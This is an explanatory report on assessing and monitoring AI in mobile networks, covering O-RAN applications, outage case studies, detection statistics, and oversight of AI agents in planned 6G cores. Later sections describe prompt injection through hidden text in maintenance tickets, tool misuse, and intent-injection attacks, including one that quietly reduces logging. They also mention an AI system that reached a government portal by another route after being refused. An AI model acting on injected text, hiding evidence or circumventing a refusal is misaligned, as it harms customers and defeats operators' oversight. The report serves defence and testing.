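Operators take the first two steps before collecting evidence because customers may be losing service. They have to collect it before the later steps, which can destroy it. For example, restarting the near-real-time controller erases the temporary policies that an rApp sent to it. Legal deadlines for reporting an outage may also be running by then.

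A controller can isolate a suspect application to different degrees. In their work on checking applications' code, Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that the controller could reduce the application's permissions or remove it from the control loop while still observing it. If that isn't enough, the controller could quarantine the application for inspection or deactivate it, and the application would return only through the normal installation checks. Observing an application that still runs but controls nothing has an advantage over deactivating it, because its behaviour may reveal what the attacker wanted. Isolating a data source is more disruptive because every application that reads it loses that input.

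The most recent backup of a model may be unsound. If false records began in March and the rApp retrained in April, the April version may have learned from them even if nobody noticed them until May. The operator should go back to a version trained before the first false record and test it on trusted data.

Someone also has to decide whether the case goes to the maintenance team or the security team. Salvat Lozano and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps delays and data losses within the range that congestion or a configuration error would produce, so that the case goes to maintenance. Their software uses a language model to suggest where engineers should look first. In 280 experiments on a physical O-RAN network, it identified the type of degradation in 90 percent of cases and its location in 96 percent. A person still has to choose the team. All 280 cases were attacks, so the results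 don't show how well the software would handle ordinary faults. It is safer to carry out the first three steps the same way whichever team gets the case.

### Which steps can be automatic

An automatic step should affect few cells and be easy to undo. The table applies this rule at each speed.

| Control loop | Automatic | Needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Base station, under 10 ms | Reject settings outside fixed limits; return to the rule-based method if errors rise | Switch the model off across a region; install another version |
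| Near-real-time controller, 10 ms to 1 s | Block commands outside an xApp's limits; suspend one xApp and leave handovers to the base stations | Isolate the shared data store; restart the controller |
| Non-real-time controller, over 1 s | Refuse new switch-off commands; copy the logs; turn one busy cell back on | Turn on many cells; restore an earlier model; cut off a data supplier |
| NWDAF and management software, no fixed speed | Warn other functions to stop using a prediction; hold back a new model | Change settings across the network |

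In the fastest loops, a response to an alarm always comes after some bad decisions. If a controller checks an xApp's code every five seconds and the xApp makes ten decisions a second, altered code could make 50 decisions between checks. Alimohammadi and colleagues later cut the time for a complete check of a 10-megabyte xApp to under 40 milliseconds, so a controller could check more often, but each check uses processing power that other xApps may need. Fixed limits work better here because they apply to every command before the network carries it out.

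The operator also has to decide how much evidence should trigger each step. Alimohammadi and colleagues pair each detector in their multi-layer defence with a separate mitigation unit, so an operator can change the response without changing the detector. For code checks, they suggest triggers such as repeated failures or slow answers. One failure may be innocent, for example if the operator updated the xApp but forgot to update the trusted copy. A reasonable rule would be to reduce the xApp's permissions after the first failure, recheck its code immediately, and suspend the xApp if it fails again. O-RAN has not yet standardised such rules, so controllers from different vendors may react differently to the same failure.

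### False alarms as an attack

A response is worth its cost when:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm the response would prevent, and C is the cost of responding. Suppose that only 6 percent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example with single alarms. Pausing the rApp for a night costs $40 in electricity, and an outage on a busy cell would cost $2,000. The expected benefit of pausing is 0.06 × $2,000 = $120, which is more than $40, so the operator should pause the rApp. If isolating the shared data store would disrupt other applications at a cost of $5,000, it isn't worth doing, because the expected benefit would be only $1,720 even if 86 percent of alarms were real.

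An attacker can exploit this calculation by triggering alarms on purpose. If the fallback leaves all cells on, the attack only wastes electricity. The jamming detector that Gajjar and colleagues attacked is a more serious case. When it missed jamming, the base station stayed on a fixed transmission setting that performed badly. If an operator chose that setting as the fallback, an attacker could cause the same poor performance just by making the detector look unreliable. The fallback should instead assume that jamming may be present.

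The operator should assess what an attacker would gain by triggering each fallback. It can also treat repeated fallbacks as a warning sign and investigate if three occur in one district within a week. A minimum time in fallback stops the network from switching back and forth, but it also prolongs the damage from each false alarm. For a response that affects many cells, it is better to require evidence from a second, independent source.

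Responses that block users need particular care because they can also cut off legitimate phones. Giustini and colleagues' defence against signalling storms sometimes did this.

### The AT&T outage of 2024

A protective response can cause a much larger outage than the fault that triggered it. This happened to AT&T, according to the US Federal Communications Commission's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). An employee made a configuration error and conventional automation spread the effects, with no AI involved.

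At 2:42 a.m., an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network during routine maintenance. Downstream equipment had no controls to stop the error and passed it on. Three minutes later, the network entered "Protection Mode", an automatic response meant to keep the failure from reaching other systems, and disconnected every device.

AT&T took almost two hours to undo the change. All the phones then tried to register again at the same time, which overwhelmed the registration systems. Registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and some calls failed for several hours after that. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency services.

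Protection Mode worked as AT&T had designed it to, but the company had not prepared for the surge of phone registrations when the mode ended. Most of the outage came after engineers had removed the original error. An operator that tests only how quickly its network can enter a fallback or restore an old version will therefore underestimate how long customers may be without service. It should also test the return to normal operation with a realistic number of phones.

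The FCC also found that nobody had reviewed the change as AT&T's own rules required, and that AT&T had not tested it adequately before or after installation. Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same controls and added them. It later adopted procedures to prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required reviews have taken place. The FCC's follow-up notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), recommends wider precautions, including a written plan for undoing each change and a laboratory test that simulates both the network and its load. All of these precautions had been published industry advice for almost a decade or more.

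The power-saving rApp can't disconnect a whole country, but its fallback could still turn on hundreds of cells at once. Phones would start moving to those cells, and other applications would react to the sudden change in load. The operator can reduce this risk by turning the cells on in small groups, starting with the busiest areas, and checking throughput after each group.

### Linking each risk to a signal

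Different teams often keep risk scores and alarms in separate documents. *Security Assurance in 5G-Advanced (3GPP Release 18)* (Egho-Promise, Udoh and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by matching each threat to a control and a measurement. For false data sent to the NWDAF, the control is a data integrity check, and one measurement is the number of records whose digital fingerprint doesn't match their contents.

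An operator also needs to know what value should cause concern, who must act, and what would make the score out of date. The table gives examples with invented thresholds and scores.

| Risk and score | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Reassess when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False load reports to the power-saving rApp: 3 | Gap between reported load and traffic delivered by the core | 20 percentage points for 15 minutes | Energy team | Any account gains write access to the records |
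| Poisoned load history: 6 | Disagreement between the current model and the frozen one | 1 percent of decisions about busy cells | Energy team | The rApp retrains or gets a new data source |
| Compromised traffic-steering xApp: 6 | Failed code checks; commands outside its district | Two failures in a row; any such command | Radio operations team | The xApp gets a new version or permission |
| Drift in the NWDAF load forecast: 4 | Average error in each area | A cumulative-sum alarm | Core network team | A large venue opens or closes |

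The last column matters because a risk can rise without producing any unusual measurements. For example, a new account with write access makes an attack easier even if nobody ever misuses it.

The owner must be someone who will see the alarm. On July 8, 2026, a timing server at the Australian operator Telstra restarted after a repair and began sending the network a date in 2006. AI had no part in this failure either. The fault began at 2:50 a.m., but Telstra did not see widespread signs of trouble until 4:20, according to Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review that Telstra commissioned. The timing system's alarms did not appear in the standard monitoring tools, and the few people who checked them did so only during business hours. By the time the effects of the repair became known, the two main timing engineers involved in it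 were on mandatory rest, and support staff could not find out whom else to contact. More than 600 attempts to call emergency services failed, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026).

An owner should therefore be a role that is staffed day and night. For the power-saving rApp, the energy team might own the risk, while the operations centre receives the alarm at night and has authority to pause the rApp.

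### Testing continuous security assurance

Egho-Promise and colleagues at QA Higher Education and the University of Lancashire also built a system that acts on its measurements. It collects them every five seconds, and a neural network compares them with normal behaviour. If the difference is more than three standard deviations above its usual level, the system raises an alert. A set of rules then determines the response, such as isolating an application or undoing a policy change.

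The researchers ran nine kinds of attack ten times each on an emulated network and collected 90 samples of normal traffic for comparison. The system detected 86 of the 90 attacks, taking 20.1 seconds on average, and raised two false alarms. When an attacker changed a policy in the core network, the system detected the change in 14 seconds and restored the old policy in another six.

This is good evidence that a system can detect some attacks on a small emulated network and automatically reverse at least one kind. But with only 90 attacks, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent, and the true false-alarm rate from about 1 to 8 percent. At one check a minute, the measured false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent would produce about 32 false alarms a day. The researchers warn that false alarms could lead an automated system to slow valid traffic.

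The researchers report 94 percent accuracy for false data sent to the NWDAF, with the weakest results for small changes that resembled normal variation. Ten runs can't produce a rate of 94 percent, so the figure must come from another count, which they do not explain. The test used their own anomaly detector to imitate the NWDAF's data collection and reporting, rather than a full NWDAF. The rest of the core used open-source software based mostly on Release 17. They simulated the phones and base stations, and none of the nine attacks targeted an xApp or rApp.

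The claim that the system responds 99.8 percent faster also needs care. It compares the 20.1 seconds with an average of 4.1 hours for manual investigation, which comes from earlier literature rather than from timing human investigators on the same attacks. The 4.1 hours also include investigation, while the researchers define the 20.1 seconds as the time from the start of an attack to the alert.

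Whether 20 seconds is fast enough depends on the model. An rApp that chooses cells every 15 minutes would make at most one decision in that time, but an xApp making ten decisions a second would make about 200.

### One cycle for the power-saving rApp

In January, an operator accepts the risk of false load reports at a score of 3. As in the earlier worked example, the severity is 3, and the likelihood is 1 because the operator has restricted write access and requires signed records.

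One Friday evening in May, an alarm goes off because a cell's recorded load is 8 percent, while the core is sending the cell enough traffic to fill 70 percent of its capacity. The rApp has just switched off a neighbouring cell because its recorded load was also low. The controller automatically blocks further switch-off commands and copies the logs, and an engineer turns the neighbouring cell back on.

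According to the logs, a third-party rApp wrote the false records. An administrator had given it write access during an upgrade in March and had added its signing key to the accepted list. The security team confirms that someone altered the rApp to falsify the records.

| Stage | Severity × likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January: the operator accepts the risk | 3 × 1 | 3, Medium |
| May: the security team confirms the manipulation | 3 × 2 | 6, High |
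| Next day: the operator removes the write access and the key | 3 × 2, until the retest | 6, High |
| Two weeks later: the retest succeeds | 3 × 1 | 3, Medium |

The likelihood rises to 2 because an attacker no longer needs an administrator's account. The O-RAN method has no factor for past incidents, so the attack itself does not change the score. But it shows that the January score was based on a false assumption and that the risk had been 6 since March. If the operator had required a reassessment whenever an account gained write access, it could have found the problem two months before the attack. If investigators discover that the attacker could reach the records from the internet, the likelihood should be 3 and the score 9.

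Removing the access need not disrupt other applications, because O-RAN's access rules let the operator withdraw one rApp's permission and leave the others in place. The score should stay at 6 until tests confirm that the change worked.

In the retest, engineers try to write a record with the third-party rApp's old account and key, and the system rejects both. They place a false record in a laboratory copy of the network and confirm that the alarm reaches the engineer on duty. They also find that the power-saving rApp was retrained in April, when false records may already have been present, so they restore the February version and repeat the deployment tests on it. They then search the records since March for other false entries and check every other model that reads them.

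The new score is the same as in January, but the operator now has a test result to support it and an alarm for new write permissions.

### When there are no alarms

A year without alarms might suggest that an operator can lower its scores. That depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect an attack. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of an attack during the year, and ignore false alarms for simplicity. If the detector catches a share d of attacks, the probability that an attack happened despite the silence is:

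0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

Suppose an operator estimates a 10 percent chance of an attack in a given year, and the year passes without an alarm. If its detector catches 96 percent of attacks, the probability that an attack went unnoticed is about 0.4 percent, so the lack of alarms is reassuring. If the detector catches half of them, the probability is about 5 percent. If it catches none, the probability is still 10 percent, and the lack of alarms is no evidence either way. An operator that has never tested its detector doesn't know which of these cases applies.

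d also differs between attacks. A detector may catch crude false reports but miss slow poisoning, so the absence of an alarm is evidence only against the kinds of attack it has caught in tests. Salvat Lozano and colleagues add that a network's resilience can hide an attack. For example, several O-RAN interfaces automatically resend lost messages, so an attacker who destroys some messages may cause only slight delays at first.

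Operators can measure their detection rate by regularly adding false records to a copy of the live data and checking whether the alarm reaches the right person. If all 20 tests with one kind of false record succeed, operators can be about 95 percent confident that the detection rate for that kind is above 86 percent (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). They should repeat the tests whenever the detector, the model or the alarm's route changes.

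A lack of alarms can also be a warning sign. If a detector normally raises ten false alarms a day and has raised none for a week, someone should check that it is still connected.

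## Assessing and monitoring AI agents and planned 6G designs

The power-saving rApp can only read load figures and choose cells to switch off. An AI agent is built on a language model, so it can read almost any text, and it may have permission to use dozens of network tools. Its work usually starts from an intent, a statement of the result that an operator or customer wants from the network.

Suppose a broadcaster sends its mobile operator this intent: "Give our six cameras smooth live video from the stadium on Saturday from 6 to 10 p.m." The operator's AI agent has to identify the devices and cells involved, check whether there is enough capacity, and change the settings. The operator still needs an inventory, risk scores and monitoring, but an agent can fail in ways that a load-forecasting model can't.

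### What changes with an agent

A false load report can mislead the rApp only about load, but false text can give an agent a new task, because a language model receives its instructions and data in the same form. This attack is called prompt injection. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user sends the hostile request, from indirect injection, in which someone plants it in an email, document, ticket or tool output that the agent will read. For example, a line hidden in a maintenance ticket about the stadium could tell the agent to send the cameras' traffic somewhere else. An attacker who can get text into the ticket could do this without an account on the operator's network.

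The same paper describes a less obvious attack, in which someone persuades the agent to use a permitted tool for an unapproved purpose. For example, the broadcaster might ask for priority for its office phones as well as its cameras. An ordinary access check would allow this because the agent is permitted to set priorities, so the check has to cover the purpose of a tool call as well as the tool. Some requests are just off-topic, such as a question about Saturday's weather, and a monitor that treats them as attacks will waste the security team's time.

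Tools also give an agent permissions. If the agent acts through its own powerful account, a customer with few permissions can act with the agent's. It is safer to give the agent only the requester's permissions for each task.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents, so one agent's mistake becomes another's input. If five agents work in a chain and each passes on a correct result 98 percent of the time, the chain is right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), assuming that their errors are independent and none of them corrects another. Agents built on the same language model may also share its weaknesses, so a second agent is a poor check on the first. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) argues that in a 6G network whose agents all derive from one foundation model, a flaw in that model affects the entire network. An operator can avoid this by using ordinary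 software for the checks.

*6G Needs Agents* (2026) adds false telemetry and agents that impersonate other agents to the list of threats. It also warns that small, compressed models may behave less predictably under attack. An operator that tests a full-size model and then installs a compressed one has to repeat the tests on the compressed one.

### One intent from request to configuration

The table follows the broadcaster's request and shows a check at each step.

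| Step | What happens | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The operator's interface accepts the text | Who sent it, and do the six cameras belong to that customer? |
| Interpret | The agent turns the text into devices, place, time and data rate | Is anything missing or contradictory? |
| Observe | The agent reads the load on the stadium's cells | Do the figures fit a match evening, and do independent measurements agree? |
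| Plan | The agent proposes a change of priority | Is there enough capacity, and did the agent have a good option to choose? |
| Compare with policy | Fixed rules examine the proposed configuration | Does it override a block or another customer's guarantee? |
| Approve | A simulator estimates the effects, and a person reviews large changes | Does service for other users stay within limits? |
| Execute | The agent calls the tools | Does each call match the approved plan? |
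| Verify | The operator measures the video | Do the cameras get their data rate, and do the settings expire at 10 p.m.? |

The word "smooth" doesn't specify a data rate, so the agent should ask the broadcaster for one or use a published default. If it guesses, every later step may work correctly but fulfill the wrong request. *Knowledge-Guided LLM for Intent-Driven Service Orchestration* (2026) built a set of 200 test intents that includes such gaps, as well as contradictions. One contradictory intent asks for a connection through a geostationary satellite with a delay below 100 milliseconds. These satellites are about 35,800 km above the equator, so a signal needs about 240 milliseconds to go up and come back down. Fixed rules can reject this request without a language model.

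An operator can also check the interpretation by translating the deployed configuration back into an intent. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that do this. If the configuration for the cameras translates back to "priority for all devices in the stadium", there was an error in translating the original intent.

The middle steps contain three checks that *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines for software that makes network decisions from language. An observation check makes sure that the decision uses the right information about the network. Suppose the six cameras need 10 megabits per second each, and the stadium cell can carry 100 on the uplink. On Saturday afternoon, other users take 20, so the cell seems to have enough capacity for the cameras' 60. But on a match evening other users take 50, which would bring the total to 110.

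A feasibility check catches this by adding up the demands. The check belongs in ordinary software, which adds them up the same way every time and can include what other customers have already reserved.

The coverage check is easier to overlook. Let C be the set of options offered to the agent and A the set of acceptable answers. The agent can choose correctly only if the two sets overlap:

K = 1 if C ∩ A ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

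If the only options are "raise the cameras' priority" and "do nothing", K is 0, because the first harms the spectators and the second fails the broadcaster. The agent should then ask for another option, such as a temporary cell. Li and colleagues found that the same engine asked for a new option in 45 of 48 cases that had no suitable one, but referred only 4 of 120 cases onward when it had to recognise that a network route was infeasible. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent that recognises when it has no suitable option on one task will do so on another.

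For the policy check, *NetInspector* (2026) provides a useful set of test cases. It sorts policy violations into three security threats: privilege escalation, isolation bypass and denial of service. One kind of violation arises from the network's hierarchy. For example, a rule may block a group of devices from a server, while a new intent grants access to one device in that group. The rule and the intent name different things, so a search for identical names would miss the conflict.

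A service can still fail after a tool confirms that it has accepted a command. For example, the base station may acknowledge the new priority while the cameras still get too little capacity. Li and colleagues treat a valid format, a correct decision and a verified outcome as separate things to report, and the operator's log should also record them separately.

### Deadlines and conflicts

AI agents respond more slowly than a base station. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (2026) concludes from one system's reported timings that language-model reasoning should run on the non-real-time side, away from time-critical control. With this arrangement, an agent could set limits for a traffic-steering xApp but would not choose individual handovers.

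Testing an AI agent with one request at a time can miss delays that build up when requests queue. Suppose an agent handles requests one by one, taking 4 seconds each, and a new one arrives every 3 seconds. After an hour it has received 1,200 requests and finished 900, so the newest one waits 20 minutes. Li and colleagues measured the same effect in a decision process with a 10-second limit. It met the limit for every isolated request, but for none when about five requests arrived each second.

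Of the 139 groups of papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, 50 claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four supported the claim with a matching measurement. Those four systems all combined language processing with conventional computation. When a vendor gives a response time, the operator should ask how many requests were arriving at the time and whether timing ended when the tool sent its acknowledgement or when the result was measured.

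Like xApps, agents can also conflict with each other, for example when one serves the broadcaster and another tries to save energy. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* recommends tracing such a conflict back to the intents behind it, because compatible intents can still lead to conflicting actions. If the intents themselves contradict each other, a person has to choose between them; otherwise, changing one action is enough. Even when all the actions are consistent, the broadcaster's video may still freeze.

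Checking every pair of applications takes much more work as the number of applications grows, because N applications form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. The operator can reduce the work by checking only pairs that can change the same cells or settings. The paper also cites evidence that a malicious function can manipulate conflict resolution by exaggerating how much it needs a certain setting, so the arbiter should use independent measurements where possible.

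### The intent-injection study

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs published a study of adversarial intent injection, their term for hiding malicious instructions among legitimate intents. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the attack worked.

The attacker has stolen a key to the interface through which customers or applications submit intents, and sends requests that look like routine updates. These intents are machine-readable, often in a structured format called JSON, so the attack does not depend on wording that tricks a language model. The researchers say it could lead to denial of service, privilege escalation, traffic redirection and backdoors. They tested only whether detectors could find the malicious intents and did not measure effects on a network.

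They built a set of 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. For the malicious intents, they wrote 20 basic attacks, including phishing and data theft, and made nine variants of each. One variant changes a rule that drops and logs certain traffic so that it still drops the traffic but keeps only limited logs. Customers would notice no difference, but an investigator would later find less evidence.

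A search for 88 suspicious terms found only about 10 percent of the malicious intents, although 96 percent of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious. This suggests that most attacks in this data set do not use obviously suspicious words.

The researchers therefore looked at sequences of up to six requests and flagged those likely to contain an attack, so a person could review them. They arranged the malicious requests in four ways: at a steady average pace, at random, speeding up and slowing down. One detector learned from labelled examples of safe and malicious requests, and the other learned only what normal activity looks like.

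| Detector | Result across the four patterns |
|---|---|
| Trained on labelled examples | Caught about 75 to 96 percent of sequences containing an attack |
| Trained on normal activity | Caught the most in three patterns, but missed about a third of sequences at the steady pace |
| Earlier method that judges one request at a time | Caught roughly 50 to 60 percent of malicious cases |

The advantage of reading sequences may be smaller than it looks, because some of the gain could come from having several chances to catch the same attacker. If a detector catches 55 percent of single malicious requests and its errors are independent, it has an 80 percent chance of flagging at least one of two (1 − 0.45²) and a 91 percent chance of flagging at least one of three. A longer sequence also offers more chances for a false alarm, and Markovic reports no false-alarm rates, which an operator would need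 to decide how many reviewers to assign.

The labels add another uncertainty because the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious, together about 12 percent of the total, to represent ambiguous cases. A detector that recognised every original attack would score lower because of these changes.

The researchers also created the timing patterns themselves. A real attacker might send one harmful request and stop, or copy the customer's usual rhythm. The study is reasonable evidence that sequences contain useful information, but an operator can't treat 96 percent as the share of attacks it would catch.

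Other artificially constructed collections of injected attacks can easily give detectors an accidental shortcut. *AgentDrift* (2026) contains 12,536 recorded agent runs. In 2,850 of the 3,136 runs where the attacker took full control, the injected text arrived at the third step. A detector could score well by flagging whatever arrives at that step, and the paper lists this among its limitations. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tries to remove such shortcuts by putting harmless and malicious instructions in the same positions and adding harmless sentences with alarming words. It also tests detectors on kinds of attack absent from the training data.

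An operator can do the same with its own past intents. "Drop all traffic from the old test server" sounds hostile but may be a routine request, so the test set should include many requests like it. The operator should also keep every variant of some attacks out of the training data, because a detector trained on one variant may recognise a reworded copy and appear better than it is.

### Two designs for the 6G core

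In May 2026, 3GPP approved two approaches to AI in the 6G core for parallel study, according to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*. One adds agents to the core as new network functions. Its supporters include China Mobile, Huawei and ZTE. The other puts AI in a separate domain and keeps the existing core functions "deterministic and AI-free". Its supporters include Nokia, Ericsson, AT&T and Deutsche Telekom. SK Telecom backed both.

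Shuang and Menghan (2026), in *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network*, describe the parts of each design. They work for ZTE and China Telecom, which support placing agents inside the core. In that design, a planning agent interprets the intent, divides it into tasks and gives them to executing agents. Three kinds of function support the agents. An access function checks requests from phones and outside applications. A bridging function lets the agents call the older core functions and validates those calls. A governance function audits the plans, converts them into standard requests and monitors the network. Directories list the available agents and tools.

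In the separate-domain design, the broadcaster's request would arrive at a single entry point. Functions inside the AI domain would handle it, and a translator would turn the result into requests the ordinary core can process. Neither the function that registers phones nor the one that sets up sessions would have to run an agent.

The table compares the work for an operator. It is an inference from the two designs, since neither is a finished standard.

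| | Agents in the core | Separate AI domain |
|---|---|---|
| What to assess first | Each agent's tools, the directories, and the access, bridging and governance functions | The entry point, the translator and every request the translator can make |
| What to monitor | Messages between agents, tool calls, and the plans that governance accepts or rejects | Requests crossing the translator, and activity inside the domain |
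| How an error could spread | From one agent to another, then through any core function they can call | Through valid but harmful requests from the translator |
| What to test when switching AI off | Whether ordinary functions can take over tasks that agents have started | Whether the core works without the domain and removes its leftover settings |

The separate domain is probably easier to assess, because the operator can write down the translator's permitted requests and record them all in one place. An agent that misreads an intent can still do harm with a permitted request, such as one that cuts the wrong customer's priority. The operator also has to test what happens to half-finished requests if the translator becomes overloaded or fails.

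The designs differ less if the governance function works as intended, because it also converts an agent's decision into a standard request. However, Shuang and Menghan note that the supporting functions may share a location with the agents or with other core functions. An operator should check that a compromised agent can't alter the function meant to restrain it.

How agents call the core may matter more than where they run. One option limits them to procedures that 3GPP has already defined, which a laboratory can test one by one. Another lets agents compose new procedures from tools as they go. With 20 tools and five-step plans, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. That is too many to test in practice, so the operator has to rely on limits that hold for any sequence, such as a maximum number of devices affected.

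According to ABI Research, the two camps do agree on one safeguard, which is that all AI-driven actions must pass through a control layer run by the operator, which can override or completely disable the AI. ABI expects 3GPP to specify both designs and leave the choice to operators and vendors. The question was still open in October, when *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reported on the study. That month, Huawei outlined a core organised around agents' tasks but gave no deployment schedule, according to *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft* (EconoTimes, 2026).

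### AI in 3GPP's security study

3GPP's security group, SA3, is studying 6G security separately from the core architecture. Its draft *Study on Security for the 6G System* (TR 33.801-01, 2026) will guide 3GPP's binding rules. Version 0.3.0, from February 2026, lists seven security areas, none of which is AI. The seventh covers collecting security monitoring data from the core, the management system and phones' communication with the network. Such data could help detect a misused agent, but the draft does not yet specify any for that purpose.

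Much of the draft has only headings, with the threats and requirements still to be written. The only risk analysis it works through is for short control messages between phones and base stations.

In October 2025, Huawei, its subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed that 3GPP add a security area for AI, covering threats to and from AI, the authentication of AI components, and AI services for applications. Other companies asked whether the work would look inside the models. 3GPP's *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025) records that it would not, and a note added to the proposal places the design and security of algorithms outside 3GPP's scope.

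In February 2026, a broader group made up of Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei, ZTE and ten other organisations co-signed another proposal, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). It proposed an area for the security and privacy of 6G's AI architectures and left out the earlier note excluding algorithms. Version 0.3.0 contains neither proposal, so 3GPP had not adopted the exclusion at that point. The missing note doesn't mean that 3GPP will test models, because the February text concerns architectures.

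Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* still expects SA3 to set standards for the security of AI systems, and argues that threat and risk analysis has to continue as each release adds capabilities. For agents, this would mean reassessing the whole chain when a new release adds a tool, even if the language model stays the same.

If 3GPP leaves algorithms to implementers, vendors would design the protections and operators would have to ask for proof that they work. Other bodies cover parts of the problem. ETSI has a technical report, *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), and the O-RAN Alliance deals with models on its controllers. The ITU has started work on multi-agent systems that run on users' devices, according to ITU-T's liaison statement to other groups, *LS/i on SG17 new work item X.sr-taimas* (2026). None of this replaces testing an operator's own agent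 with the tools that agent uses. *6G Needs Agents* calls for test suites designed for telecom agents, including tests with injected prompts and partly corrupted telemetry.

### How much autonomy to allow

*TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and suppliers, urges operators to limit agents' authority and verify what they do. *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* (Telecompaper) reports that the association is also preparing a certificate for trustworthy AI governance with Accenture, a consulting company. Such a certificate could show that a company has sensible procedures, but an operator would still have to test whether a particular agent stays within its limits.

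Pearce asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if it can't prove what the agent did and why. His article mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. A network agent that receives a refusal might likewise look for another tool to get the same result. If an agent is refused and then tries a different route to the same setting, the operator should treat that as a reason to pause the agent.

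*Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes Ericsson's plan for operators' support and business systems, in which agents coordinate customer service, pricing and network changes from a single intent. In the 6G core, however, Ericsson supports the separate AI domain. These positions are compatible because management software can tolerate the delay from a check that would hold up a phone call.

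Nokia and AT&T also support the separate domain. This shows where they want agents to run in the core, but leaves open how many decisions those agents should make alone. Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks* describes a framework that the operators' alliance NGMN has published for introducing agents. Level 4 is the second highest on the industry's usual scale from 0 to 5.

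A single level of autonomy for the whole network is too coarse for a risk assessment. An operator could reasonably let an agent read load figures without supervision, set camera priorities within limits, and only recommend changes to a cell's power. The operator can then extend each permission separately as evidence accumulates.

### A risk record for an agent

The rApp needed only one row in the inventory, but an agent needs a row for each tool because the tools determine how much harm a mistake can do. The limits below are invented examples for the agent that handles the broadcaster's request.

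| Tool | Permitted without approval | Requires a person's approval | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read network data | Load and coverage in the customer's area | Other areas | Subscribers' messages and locations |
| Set device priority | Up to 10 of the customer's own devices, for up to 12 hours | More devices or a longer period | Devices of other customers |
| Change cell power | None | Any change, after a simulation | Switching off the last cell covering a street |
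| Change security rules or logging | None | None | Everything |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never change another customer's settings", is useful guidance, but injected text may override it. The limits should also apply to the total across requests. Otherwise, an attacker could split one large change into 50 requests for 10 devices each.

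Limiting what an agent can change lowers its risk score under the O-RAN method. Suppose someone with a stolen interface key can make the agent change any cell in a region. The severity is 3, and the likelihood is also 3 because the interface accepts requests from the internet, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. If the agent can change only the priority of the customer's own 10 devices, the severity falls to 1 and the score to 3. This reduction doesn't depend on whether a detector recognises the attack.

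Approval works only if the reviewer sees the actual change. The control software should show the reviewer the original intent, the old and new settings and the simulator's results, because an agent misled by injected text may also write a misleading summary. At three minutes each, 200 approvals a day would take 10 hours, and tired reviewers would soon approve everything. It is better to limit what the agent can do alone and require approval only for a few changes with large effects.

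### Trials in a simulated network

Before giving an agent access to a live network, the operator can test it on a digital twin, using accounts that don't work on real equipment. The tests should include ordinary intents, the same intents reworded, missing details, contradictions and hostile text in tickets. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* suggests measuring accuracy, repeatability, compliance with constraints, delay and any conflicts the agent introduces.

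Each test should be run many times, because a language model may respond differently to the same request. If an injected ticket leads to a harmful action 5 percent of the time, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 runs will produce no harmful action (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The operator should count a forbidden tool call as a failure even when the outer controls block it, since those controls may have a gap elsewhere.

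The agent can then go live in stages, like the power-saving rApp, starting with reversible tasks for a few customers. It should be tested in the simulator again whenever it gets a new language model, a new tool or a change to its standing instructions. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract should forbid unannounced updates.

### The action log and live monitoring

The log has to let an investigator follow the broadcaster's request all the way to the measured video. For each task, the operator should record:

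- the original intent, its sender and the permissions in force
- every text and measurement the agent read, with its source
- the versions of the language model, instructions and tools
- the plan, any approval and the name of the approver
- each tool call and its result, including refused calls
- the settings before and after, and the later measurements

The software that carries the tool calls should write this log, because an agent with write access could delete evidence of its actions. The agent's explanation of its choices may help an engineer, but it isn't proof of why the agent acted. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* recommends keeping past intents, configurations and outcomes, while protecting privacy. Access to these records should be limited because they may reveal a customer's plans or contain personal data.

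*AgentTracer* (2026) shows how such a log could help after an incident. The method starts from the harmful event and goes back to the nearest user request. It then links the tool calls into a graph, marks those that depart from the request, and traces them to the text that caused the departure. If the cameras' traffic went to the wrong address, this could lead an engineer to the maintenance ticket. The method can't find a source that the log omits, and it may miss text that the agent stored weeks earlier because it starts from the nearest request.

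During operation, a few signals deserve an alarm. The thresholds in this table are again only examples.

| Signal | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A change affects a device or cell outside the request | Injection or misinterpretation | Undo the change and pause the agent |
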